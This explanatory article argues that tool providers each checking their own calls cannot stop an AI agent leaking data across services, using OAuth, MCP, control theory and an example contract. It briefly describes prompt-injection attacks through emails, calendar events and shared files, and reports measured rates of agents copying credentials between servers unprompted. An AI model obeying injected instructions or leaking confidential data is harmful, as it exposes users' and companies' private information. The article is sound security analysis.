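# Why a single tool provider cannot enforce information-flow rules across an AI agent's tools

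## How an AI agent comes to hold separate permissions for separate services

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a user's request. A tool call is a request, with arguments, to a service or program, which returns a result. For example, the agent might search a mailbox, open a file or post a message. One agent often works across several online services, often run by different companies. A tool provider is an organisation that runs one of these services and sets the rules for access to it. Each provider checks the calls that arrive at its own service. Between calls, the agent carries text from one service to another, and rules about this movement of text are called information-flow policies.

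Computer scientists have studied information-flow policies since the 1970s, mostly for single machines under one owner. Agents raise the problem of enforcing these policies across companies that share no system and may not know of each other. How much a tool provider can do about this depends on the loop that moves text through an agent and the permission system that gives the agent access to each service.

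### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The client is the software that runs the agent. It holds the agent's credentials, calls services and passes data between the model and the tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes the usual design before proposing changes to it. In that design, the client sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model returns either a plain answer or a structured request for a tool call, which the client can tell apart by format. The model cannot make a call itself, so the client either makes the requested call or refuses.

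The client then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may request another call, and the client repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. This might take two turns for a simple task and hundreds for a complicated one.

A model's context is everything it receives on a given turn. Each message carries a tag for its role (developer's instructions, user's request, model's output or tool's result), but the client joins all the messages into a single string before the model processes them. A contract from a file service therefore sits in the same string as the user's request and a web page the agent fetched earlier. When the model writes the arguments of its next call, it can copy, shorten, translate or combine any of that text. The basic loop doesn't record which earlier result a given phrase came from.

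This mixing also makes agents useful. A user who asks an agent to post a summary of a file to a chat channel wants text from one service to reach another, and a client that blocked all such movement could not fulfill that request.

### One grant of access

A user could let an AI agent act on their behalf in a service by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012) lists several problems with sharing passwords this way. The outside program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot shut out one program without changing the password for all of them. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that gives limited access. In the framework's example, a person lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without telling the printing service her password.

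A newer version, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, is still a working draft, but the arrangement of roles is the same. The resource owner is the person whose data is at stake. The client is the program that wants access. The authorization server issues access tokens after the owner, or in a workplace sometimes an administrator, consents. The resource server is the API that receives a call, checks the token and returns data or acts. (An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people, use a service.)

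Suppose an office worker named Dana wants her agent to read documents in her company's file service. The grant goes like this:

1. The client opens Dana's browser at the file service's authorization server, with a request that names the permission it wants.
2. Dana signs in there. The authorization server shows her what the client is asking for, and she approves. Her password never passes through the client.
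3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every call it makes to the file service's API. The API validates the token and, if all is well, returns the file.

The token has a scope and an audience. The scope is a named permission, such as "read files", and can be broad or narrow. Google offers one scope that lets an application see and download every file in a user's Drive, and another that covers only the particular files the person uses with that application. The audience is the one service for which the token is valid. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig explain in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* that a scope typically concerns what access the client wants, while the audience concerns where the client will use that access. A service that receives a token with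 a restricted audience cannot use it at a second service, because the token is not valid there.

Hardt and his co-authors point out that under OAuth the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token. After that, if the token itself represents the access, the resource server only needs to check that the token is valid. Many file services also check on each call that the user may open the particular document. But Dana consents before the agent has read anything, so that consent cannot depend on what the agent later finds or what it does with it.

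### The same grant, once per service

Dana also wants the agent to post messages in a chat service run by another company. The client repeats the procedure with a different authorization server and consent screen, and receives a different token. Slack, for example, has its own authorization and token addresses, and an agent that sends messages through Slack's tools needs the "chat:write" scope, which is separate from the scopes for searching public channels, private channels and direct messages. Dana's agent now holds two tokens. The file service's consent screen covers files and the chat service's covers messages, but no one asks her about the combination.

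OAuth does not require separate grants for separate services. One authorization server can issue tokens for several resource servers, and large organisations often route their logins through a single identity provider. But when two services belong to unrelated companies, an agent normally needs a separate grant for each.

Agents now connect to many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A provider that supports MCP runs an MCP server, which lists its tools on request and accepts calls to them in a fixed format. MCP's rules for tools allow the language model to find and call them on its own initiative, but recommend that a person always be able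 to refuse a call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes its permission system from OAuth. A protected MCP server is a resource server and must reject any token issued for a different server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and programs on the user's own machine typically get their credentials by other means, but for a remote service the process is close to the one Dana went through. When a client calls a new server without a token, the server refuses the request and tells the client which authorization server to use and, usually, which scopes to request. This makes it easy to add services. Permissions can also grow during use. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can name the missing scope in its response, and the client then requests the old scopes and the new one together.

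MCP and OAuth use the word "client" differently. MCP calls the whole program that runs the agent a "host", which contains one "client" for each server, while OAuth treats the whole program as the client. MCP keeps the servers apart by design. The full conversation stays with the host, and one of the protocol's stated principles is that a server should not be able to read all of it or "see into" other servers. This is a sensible privacy protection, since few users would want their chat provider to receive a copy of everything the agent read in their files. It also leaves the host as the only party in the protocol that handles data from every service.

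The July 2026 revision of MCP makes it even clearer that the model carries data between tools. It removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in the next call. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers recommend this pattern partly because a model can combine such identifiers across tools. The model can do the same with any other text in its context.

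### Prompt injection

Text that enters an agent's context can also change what the agent does. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in data it reads as if that text were an instruction. This works because the user's request and the fetched data arrive in one string, and current models cannot reliably tell which sentences come from the user. An attacker needs no password or access to the agent, only a way to put words where the agent will read them. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers recounted on the Model Context Protocol blog that researchers had carried out an attack of this kind through the description of a Google Calendar event, using an agent that also had a tool for running code on the user's machine. The maintainers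 use a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns of data theft wherever an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to communicate with the outside. A single service may supply only one of the three, but users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the maintainers conclude that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server".

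### Two kinds of rule

Dana's situation, in its simplest form, has one document and one channel.

| | File service | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One company | Another company |
| What the agent's token allows | Reading files | Posting messages |
| The item in question | A confidential contract | A project channel |
| People who can read it | Dana, Lee | Dana, Lee, Sam |

Both permissions are legitimate. Dana is allowed to read the contract, and she has allowed her agent to read it for her. She also belongs to the channel and has allowed her agent to post there.

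She asks the agent to tell the channel where the supplier deal stands. The client fetches the contract with the first token and adds its text to the context. The model drafts an update that includes a sentence from the contract saying the price falls by 12 per cent if delivery slips past March. The client posts the update with the second token, and Sam, who cannot open the contract, reads the sentence in the channel.

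An access rule governs who may obtain a piece of data. "May Dana's agent read this file?" is a question of this sort, and the file service can answer it from the token and the contract's list of readers. An information-flow policy governs where the data may go after someone has read it: "May text from this file reach people who cannot open it?" If R is the set of people who may open the file, and M is the set of people who can read the place where the text is going, then a policy that answers no to that question allows the move only when

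M ⊆ R,

that is, when everyone at the destination could have opened the file anyway. Here R is {Dana, Lee} and M is {Dana, Lee, Sam}. Sam is in M and not in R, so the policy forbids the post, although every access rule along the way permits the call it governs.

Read strictly, the policy would also stop the agent from posting the date the parties signed, which Dana might think harmless and might be entitled to share. Any workable system will need a way to make exceptions. But the pricing sentence is a clear case for blocking, because a company that restricts a contract to two people presumably does not want a third to read its terms in a chat window.

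Dana could have made the same mistake by copying the sentence and pasting it into the channel herself. Access control has always relied on people who may read a document to use some judgement about repeating it. With an agent, much of that judgement passes to the model. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users' requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trustworthy. An attacker could make matters worse by sharing a file with Dana that contains an instruction to quote the contract's pricing terms in the agent's next update. The calls that reach the two companies can be identical with or without an attacker. The file service receives a valid request to read, the chat service receives a valid request to post, and nobody has stolen a credential or exceeded a scope.

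## What a tool provider can see of an agent's session

Dana's chat service deals with her agent through two servers. The authorization server grants access, and the API (OAuth's resource server) carries out the calls. Her file service has its own pair. A company that runs both servers for its service can combine their records, but the two servers receive different information at different times.

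### What reaches the authorization server

For the chat service, the record of Dana's grant builds up like this:

1. The request that opens the grant contains the client's identifier, the scope it wants ("chat:write"), a return address for the browser and, under MCP's rules, a "resource" parameter with the address of the service where the client will use the token.
2. Once Dana has approved, the authorization server has her identity, her decision and the time.
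3. The client's request to exchange its code for a token goes directly to the authorization server and repeats the resource parameter.
4. When the token expires, the client asks for another. Tokens in the examples that Campbell and colleagues give last an hour, so a busy agent might come back many times a day.

MCP now prefers client identifiers that are web addresses, where the authorization server can look up a description of the program. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that such an address identifies the client but does not authenticate a specific agent instance. If Dana runs two copies of the same agent, one summarising contracts and one booking travel, both can present the same identifier.

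### Which server sees the calls

The authorization server often sees none of the calls a client makes with a token, because many APIs accept self-contained tokens, which are signed records that the API can check by itself. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires such a token to include the issuer, the user, the audience, the client, the times of issue and expiry, and a unique identifier. The token should also list the scopes if the client asked for any. The API checks the signature against keys that the authorization server publishes, then checks the issuer, audience and expiry time. It does not need to contact the authorization server, which therefore sees the client's requests for tokens but not its calls to the API.

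Other APIs use token introspection, in which the API sends the token to the authorization server. The server replies whether the token is still active and usually adds its scopes, user and client. The IETF, the standards body behind OAuth, warns implementers that these queries reveal to the authorization server when the client is using the API. They need not reveal much more. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a query that contains the token and an optional hint about the token's type. A service may add its own parameters, such as the client's network address, but the standard has no field for the operation or its arguments. The API may also store the reply and reuse it until the token expires, in which case the authorization server receives a query for only the first call.

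### Dana's post, field by field

The chat service's API receives the call itself. Suppose the service runs its own MCP server and uses self-contained tokens. Dana's post would arrive as one web request with roughly these contents:

| Field | Value | What the chat service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time and network address | 14:32, the address of the machine running the client | When and from where the call came |
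| Token: user | Dana's identifier | Whose permission the client is using |
| Token: client | The agent program's identifier | Which program Dana approved |
| Token: scope | chat:write | The client may post messages |
| Token: audience | The chat service's MCP server | The token is valid here |
| Token: issue and expiry | 14:05 and 15:05 | The token is current |
| Method | tools/call | The client wants to run a tool |
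| Tool name | post_message | Which tool |
| Argument: channel | The project channel | Where the text will appear |
| Argument: text | "Supplier deal nearly done. Price falls 12 per cent if delivery slips past March." | The words to post |
| Client information | Program name, version and capabilities | The client's own description of itself |

The chat service can add its own data, including the names of this channel's readers (Dana, Lee and Sam). The file service has a similar record from a minute earlier, with a different token, a "read file" tool and the contract's identifier as the argument.

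Many MCP servers receive less than this, because a server with no authentication gets the operation and the arguments but no verified user or client. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers and reported that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 real customer records.

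### What is missing from both records

Neither of the chat service's servers receives Dana's original request, the rest of the model's context or any record of the call to the file service. The text argument is only a string, and it would be identical whether Dana had typed the sentence into her request or the model had copied it from a press release or made it up. A provider could add an argument for the text's source, but the model would fill it in, and a model influenced by a prompt injection could fill in anything.

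The two companies could in principle compare logs afterwards, but privacy guidance deliberately makes this harder. For systems that must prevent tracking across services, Bertocci recommends giving the same person a different identifier in each service's tokens, so that the services cannot match their records even if they collude. Campbell and colleagues advise authorization servers to limit each token to the scopes its recipient needs, partly because a longer list reveals which other services the person uses. These measures protect Dana, but they also mean that a chat service should find no trace of her file service in her token.

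### Audience binding and token passthrough

MCP's authorization rules further limit what a provider can see. They rely on the resource parameter, which Campbell and colleagues defined to prevent one service from using a token at another. The parameter names the service to which the authorization server should restrict the token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can use it. If the chat service's token also worked at the file service, a dishonest chat company could take the token from Dana's post and use it to read her files.

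The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the July 2026 specification, requires every client to send the `resource` parameter. Protection still depends mostly on the server's own audience check, because the client cannot be sure what token it received. According to the IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), some authorization servers ignore the parameter and issue unrestricted tokens, and Campbell and colleagues' standard gives authorization servers no way to confirm to the client which audience they applied.

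The specification also bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was intended for that server, then forwards it to another API. According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, this can damage audit trails because the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart and the other API's logs may attribute calls to the wrong source. An MCP server that needs another API must instead obtain a separate token as an OAuth client.

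Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test end to end, 81 (68%) connected to an outside service through a second grant. If an independent developer runs the MCP server through which Dana's agent posts, the chat company's API receives a token issued to the developer's server. The company may never learn which agent Dana used.

Both rules protect credentials. Dana's client uses the file token at the file service and the chat token at the chat service, so it complies with both. The sentence from the contract is an ordinary tool argument, so no audience restriction applies to it.

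### What the stateless protocol changes

Until July 2026, an MCP client began by sending a handshake with its name, version and capabilities. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client attached to every later request, though issuing one was always optional (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). A provider could use the ID to group the calls from one session, but the group contained only calls to that provider. A chat service's complete session history, for example, covered only posts and searches in its own chat.

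The July revision removed both the handshake and sessions, according to the official changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and clients should identify themselves in each one. A server can still group calls by the user and client in the token. To connect particular calls, it can use the identifiers that replaced sessions, and the Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends storing the associated data under the verified user's ID. Without such an identifier, a provider may be unable to tell apart two tasks that Dana's agent carries out in the same hour with the same token. The revision also gives the provider no new information about the agent's calls to other providers.

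The new version does standardise the names of the fields that hold trace identifiers, as the maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog. Engineers use these identifiers to follow an operation through several systems. If a client kept one trace identifier for a whole task, the file service and the chat service would both receive it. The companies could then pool their logs and establish that the read and the post belonged to the same task, but they still would not know whether any text had passed from the read to the post.

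An older feature called "sampling" came closer to crossing the boundary between servers. It lets a server ask the host's model to write something, and its "allServers" setting asks the host to include context from every connected server. The maintainers had already discouraged that setting, and the July revision formally deprecates both the setting and sampling itself.

### Finer grants

The scope in Dana's token permits posting in general. Several OAuth extensions make grants more precise, and such grants might seem a natural place to record where data came from.

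Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) add a field called "authorization_details", a structured list in which the client can describe the access it wants. Instead of "chat:write", a client could ask to post in one named channel. A chat service could also define an entry such as "text from public files only", and the authorization server could write this limit into the token. But the API could not enforce the limit, because the call carries no record of where its text came from. A grant could instead quote the exact message, but then Dana would have to approve each post. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond OAuth* that many tool-call arguments depend on results the agent has not yet obtained, so nobody can write them into a grant in advance.

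Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program swap one token for another, usually to call a further service on the user's behalf. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how the new token can carry the user's identity in one field ("sub") and the agent's in another ("act"), so that the API can tell Dana from the software acting for her. This helps an investigator work out who did what. But "act" only identifies the program, so its value would be the same whether the agent posted a contract clause or a lunch invitation. And when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every API along the way trace the authority back to the person.

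Transaction tokens, described in an IETF draft, are for companies that handle an outside request through many internal services. When the request enters, the company creates a short-lived signed token containing a transaction identifier and details of the request, and each internal service passes it along unchanged. These details could include where data came from, which might be quite useful if one company ran both the files and the chat. In Dana's case, the chat company would create the token when her post arrived, after the link between the post and the contract had been lost. The file company's tokens do not help either, because they are meant for its own systems.

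Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) write in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that Rich Authorization Requests and token exchange help when the authorization service has information about the agent's job and every API can enforce the resulting limits. In their example, someone asks an agent to summarise issues from one engineering project, but the agent's credential covers many. If the agent also reads a second project, the API receives a valid read request for each, and only the organisation knows that the second was not part of the job.

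### Grants tied to a task

PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose in place of scopes, attaches the origin of data to a call. The user signs the text of the task, and the client sends the signed text to every service involved. In their example, the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

Each bank has its own language model translate the task into a short program. Ordinary deterministic code then extracts the part that determines the call this bank should expect. Chase's resulting rule requires that the recipient be the Citi card, the amount be the Citi balance divided by four, and the balance exceed $1,000. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which holds the value and the expression that produced it. The agent must attach this envelope to its transfer request. Chase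 checks Citi's signature, calculates that the payment should be $300, and accepts that amount. If the agent asks for $301 or another recipient, Chase asks the user to confirm.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing an amount, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. It stopped all 634 calls. It let all 100 tasks run without interrupting the user when the instructions spelled out every detail, and 71 when the wording was less complete. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are favourable, since most are clear and self-contained.

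An envelope records where a value came from, and the agent cannot forge it. If the file service returned the contract's signing date as a separate value, and Dana asked the agent to post that date, the chat service could verify that the date came from the contract. The pricing sentence is harder to verify because the model wrote the update in its own words. For anything a model composes, PAuth uses a placeholder that matches no actual value, so the chat service would ask Dana to approve the post. Her agent could avoid this request by putting the finished message into the task text and having her sign that. The chat service would then treat the message as Dana's own words and have no record that it came from the contract.

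Even a perfect envelope would not give the chat service enough information to enforce the rule in Dana's case. The envelope would identify the contract as the source of the text, but would not show that only Dana and Lee may open the contract. Sharma and colleagues aim to ensure that the agent does what the user asked, and they treat information-flow policies as a separate layer, so a leak that the user requests, even unknowingly, counts as authorised.

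PAuth also reduces privacy, because every participating service reads the user's task. Sharma and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a server cannot check an agent against a task it does not have. The chat company would learn that Dana is negotiating a supplier deal and keeps the contract in another company's file service, even if she never approved the post.

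## Why separate checks cannot enforce a rule about two services

Suppose the file company and the chat company both want to stop Dana's agent from copying the contract into the project channel. Each can log every call that reaches its own service and write any rule about those calls. But no pair of such rules can stop the leak without also blocking something both companies want to allow.

Three short sessions prove this. Let P be the pricing sentence from the contract.

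| Session | What happens | File service's record | Chat service's record | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | The agent reads the contract and posts P in the channel | Read contract | Post P | Forbids it |
| The dictated post | Dana types P into her request and the agent posts it | Nothing | Post P | Allows it |
| The private answer | The agent reads the contract and answers Dana in her own window | Read contract | Nothing | Allows it |

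In the dictated post, Dana might be quoting the supplier's press release, or she might have decided that Sam ought to know. Either way, the agent has not opened the contract. In the private answer, the text reaches only Dana, who is already allowed to open the contract.

The chat service receives the same call in the leak as in the dictated post. A rule always gives the same result for the same record, so if the chat service's rule accepts the dictated post, it must also accept the post in the leak. Likewise, the file service receives the same call in the leak as in the private answer, so if its rule accepts the read in the private answer, it must also accept the read in the leak. Both calls then go through, and Sam reads the sentence.

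Any pair of separate checks therefore either lets the leak through, blocks dictated posts, or blocks private answers. Neither a better classifier at the chat company nor ten years of logs would help, because the two records are identical.

Random refusals don't help either, even if the two companies agree on the random numbers in advance. If the dictated post and the private answer each succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, then the chat service refuses the post, and the file service refuses the read, each with probability at most ε. The leak fails only if one of these calls is refused, so it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if the companies wrongly refuse each of the two tasks at most 1% of the time, the leak succeeds at least 98% of the time.

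### The general form

For any session s, let F(s) be the list of calls that the file service receives and C(s) the list that the chat service receives. Each service accepts some set of records; call these sets A and B. A session gets through exactly when

F(s) ∈ A and C(s) ∈ B.

Let K be the policy, meaning the set of sessions that the companies want to permit. Let K* be the set of possible sessions whose file record matches that of some session in K and whose chat record matches that of some session in K, possibly a different one. If the two services accept every session in K, then A contains every file record that occurs in K and B contains every chat record that occurs in K, so the services also accept every session in K*.

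If K* is larger than K, no pair of separate checks can enforce the policy exactly. The leak is in K* because its file record also occurs in the private answer and its chat record also occurs in the dictated post. If K* equals K, separate checks can enforce the policy exactly, with each service accepting the records that occur in K and rejecting all others.

A rule such as "agents may not read files marked secret, and may not post more than 50 messages an hour" passes this test because each company can check its own half. A rule that forbids certain posts after certain reads usually fails it. With more than two services, K* is defined the same way, except that every service's record must match some permitted session, so there are more ways to assemble a forbidden session from permitted pieces. With only one service, the problem can disappear. For example, GitHub receives both calls when an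 agent copies text from a private GitHub repository to a public one.

### Decentralized supervisory control

Control theorists have studied this problem for decades, with factories and communication systems in mind. They model a system as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. A supervisor watches some of the events and can disable some of them. In decentralized supervisory control, several supervisors each have their own partial view. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) considers rules that constrain the whole system but only local controllers can enforce, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a solution to exist.

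*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) gives the example of a region where different supervisors watch different crossroads and tunnels. When a tunnel is blocked, supervisors elsewhere have to close the streets that lead to it, although nothing looks wrong from where they are.

Whether local supervisors can enforce a rule depends on a condition called co-observability. Roughly, whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can disable that event must have enough information to determine that it should. More exactly, suppose s is a legal sequence of events, and event a could come next but would make the sequence illegal. Then, for at least one supervisor that can disable a, there must be no sequence s′ that looks the same as s to that supervisor and after which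 a is legal.

For Dana's agent, let s be "the agent reads the contract", s′ be "Dana dictates P", and a be "the agent posts P". The rule forbids a after s but allows it after s′. Only the chat service can refuse a post, and it cannot distinguish s from s′ because it has received no call in either case, so co-observability fails. The private answer matters because it makes s legal. If the file service refused every agent that asked for the contract, s would never happen.

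*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) states the theorem for two supervisors. The supervisors can produce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if it is co-observable and controllable, where controllable means that no event outside their control can break the rule. The paper also shows that a computer can check co-observability in polynomial time when finite-state machines describe both the system and the rule. In principle, then, two companies could test a proposed rule before trying to enforce it separately. But the theory assumes that someone designs both supervisors together with a full model of the system, so two providers that have never heard of each other are in a weaker position.

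Each service could report to a central party that combines their verdicts. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) analyses this arrangement, in which each observer sends its verdict to a "fusion rule". It would separate the three sessions above. The file service reports that the agent read the contract, the chat service reports a post of P, and the fusion rule refuses the post when it has both reports. However, two unrelated companies have no such party, and even a central party would fail on some sessions. Suppose Dana asks her agent to read the contract and, in the same message, dictates P from the press release. The two services' records are then the same as in the leak, so every fusion rule must treat the two sessions alike. Ritsuka and Rudie also show that, in general, no algorithm can always determine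 whether suitable observers and a fusion rule exist.

The standard remedy is to let the supervisors communicate. Komenda and Masopust note that some decentralized problems have no solution without communication, and their method has supervisors tell each other about selected events. The signed envelopes in Sharma and colleagues' PAuth do something similar for agents by putting evidence from one service into the record of another. The file company could also tell the chat company whenever Dana's agent opens a restricted file, but Dana would lose a lot of privacy. Such communication is hard to design even in factories. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, report that protocols for exchanging information have proved extremely difficult to design, because what the supervisors communicate and what they decide depend on each other.

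Local checks are enough in some distributed systems. *Security policies for distributed systems* (Quilbeuf, Igna and colleagues, 2013) proves that filters on individual message paths can enforce a rule about the whole system, and uses a smart electricity grid as its case study. The result relies on processes that run separately and exchange messages only along specified paths, and on checks of the trusted processes. Dana's agent is the process between the two services, and nobody has verified what it does with the text it receives. The two companies only filter the messages entering and leaving it.

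### The Chinese Wall

Banks have long had a rule like this. An analyst who advises one oil company and has seen its confidential plans must not go on to advise a competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the rule into a formal model, which groups files by company and competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any file. Once she has opened a file on Oil Company A, she may open other files on that company and files on a bank, but nothing on Oil Company B.

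The files the analyst may open depend on which ones she has already opened. Brewer and Nash contrast this with the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military scheme, which decides each request using fixed labels on people and files. They conclude that the computer has to record who has accessed what. Their model keeps this record in a single table N, with a row for each person and a column for each file, and the system checks the table on every request.

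The model also covers copying. Suppose one analyst can open files on Oil Company A and a bank, and another can open files on Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. The model prevents this by barring anyone with access to one company's unsanitised information from writing to another company's files. Sanitised information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash prove that, under this rule, unsanitised information never leaves its own company's files.

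This rule would give the right answer in all three of Dana's sessions. If the contract belongs to one set of files and the channel to another, an agent that has read the contract may not post, an agent that has not read it may post, and either may answer privately. But the rule depends on the table. If the file company kept the column for the contract and the chat company kept the column for the channel, the chat company would need the file company's column to decide whether to allow a post. Brewer and Nash also require each row to stand for a person rather than a pair of a person and a program, because otherwise someone could get round the wall by using a different program for each company's files. Dana's two tokens create much the same loophole, since each company's history of her agent starts empty.

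Even with a complete table, the rule would block harmless actions, such as posting a lunch invitation after the agent has read the contract. Kessler (1992) pointed out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under the original rule a person can get write access to only one object, and only early in the life of the system. Most people want an agent that can write to more than one place.

### What guessing costs

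Suppose agents make 1,000 posts a day in the chat service and 20 of them contain text from restricted contracts. If the chat service can't tell these leaks from the good posts, it can allow every post, including the 20 leaks, or block every post, including the 980 good ones. Blocking a random half would stop about 10 leaks and 490 good posts. At any share, random blocking stops 49 good posts for every leak on average.

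Real posts differ, so a chat company could do better than this by looking for clues. Suppose it builds a detector that catches 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the good posts. It would block 67 posts a day, 49 of them harmless, and still let two leaks through. That might be tolerable if the service only asks the user to confirm, but quite annoying if it refuses outright.

The most obvious clue a chat service has is the text it is asked to post. It can search for strings with a recognisable form, such as passwords and API keys, and refuse to post them wherever they came from. This is consistent with the proof, because "no agent may post an API key" is a rule about one service's calls only. Searching the text works badly for the contract, because the chat company doesn't know what the contract contains. If the file company gave it a list of sentences to look for, the two would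 no longer be making separate checks, and the list would also block the press release. An agent rarely needs to copy the contract word for word anyway. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes data that leaves in an encoded form and sets of harmless-looking facts that become sensitive once an attacker combines them.

Timing is weaker evidence. The chat service might notice that a post arrived two seconds after the agent's last call, too fast for Dana to have typed it, but agents also write harmless posts that quickly, such as summaries of public web pages. The proof still holds if every record includes the time, because Dana could have dictated the same sentence at the same moment. The file company could share its log, but then the checks would not be separate, and many harmless posts also follow a file read.

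To prevent the leak, the file service could also refuse to let any agent open the contract, or the chat service could refuse all posts from agents. Both options are consistent with the proof, since the first gives up the private answer and the second gives up the dictated post. Blocking access may well be worthwhile for a handful of very sensitive files. As a general policy, either option removes the reason for connecting an agent to the service.

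### A limit for an observer of every call

The client receives every result and sends every call, so the proof does not apply to it. In the session where Dana dictates P and also asks for the contract, the client has her original message. But any observer, including the client, faces a separate obstacle, because "information from the contract reached the channel" is a statement about more than one run of the agent.

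Keep everything in a session fixed except the text of the contract: Dana's request, the other files and the model's random choices. Let post(c) be what the agent posts in the channel when the contract's text is c. The contract has no influence on the channel when

post(c) = post(c′) for every pair of possible texts c and c′.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. For example, the contract gives a 12 per cent discount and the agent posts "12 per cent". If the agent would have posted "9 per cent" had the contract given 9 per cent, the post carries information from the contract. If it would still have posted "12 per cent", because Dana dictated the figure, the post carries no information from the contract.

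An observer sees only one of these runs. An agent that always posts "Price falls 12 per cent if delivery slips past March", whatever it reads, satisfies noninterference. Yet on the day it reads the real contract, it makes the same calls as an agent that copies from it. So nobody can establish a violation from the log of a single run, however complete. By contrast, a single run can break the rule "the agent never posts P". Properties like noninterference, which hold or fail for a whole set of runs, are called hyperproperties.

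Information can also move without any text being copied. Dana might ask her agent to react to a message with a thumbs-up if the contract contains a penalty clause. Anyone who knows about her request then learns something about the contract from whether the emoji appears.

An observer of every call can only approximate whether the agent's posts depend on the contract. It can assume that everything the agent posts after reading the contract depends on it. This is safe, but it blocks the lunch invitation, as the Chinese Wall does. It can look for copied text, but this misses the emoji and may flag the press release. Or it can rerun the agent with an altered contract and compare the posts. That is close to the definition, but it tests only the alterations that someone thought of, needs at least one extra run each time, and requires simulated tools so that the agent does not send real messages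 twice. Costa and colleagues' system FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that concerns direct copying.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem for ordinary programs by analysing the code in advance. *Information flow in a distributed security setting* (Almeida Matos and Cederquist, 2019) studies programs that move between computing domains, each with its own information-flow policy. It defines two properties of a program's behaviour that together guarantee the program will respect the relevant policies wherever it runs. This is encouraging for rules that differ between companies, but the guarantee depends on constraining the program, and a language model has no source code in which an analyst could check those constraints.

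### Copying without an attacker

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents copy credentials from one place to another with no attacker involved. They gave five models 147 office and programming tasks, such as writing a status report or moving data between systems. The agents worked through eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command line. The researchers planted fake credentials, or canaries, in the files, database tables and web pages, then searched the arguments of later tool calls for the same strings. If an agent read a canary and a later write contained it, the run counted as copying.

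Some tasks, such as an instruction to "copy everything", require the agent to copy credentials. Li and colleagues therefore labelled in advance whether each task could be completed without the credentials, and counted copying them as "policy-violating" only when it could. Each model made 723 runs, 3,615 in total, across several versions of the workspace. The policy-violating rates come from the 288 runs per model that combined realistic credentials with a task that did not need them.

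| Model | Policy-violating copying (share of 288 runs) | Any copying (of 387 runs) | Copying from one server to another (of 387 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 78 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 90 | 51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 141 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 158 | 71 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 175 | 86 |

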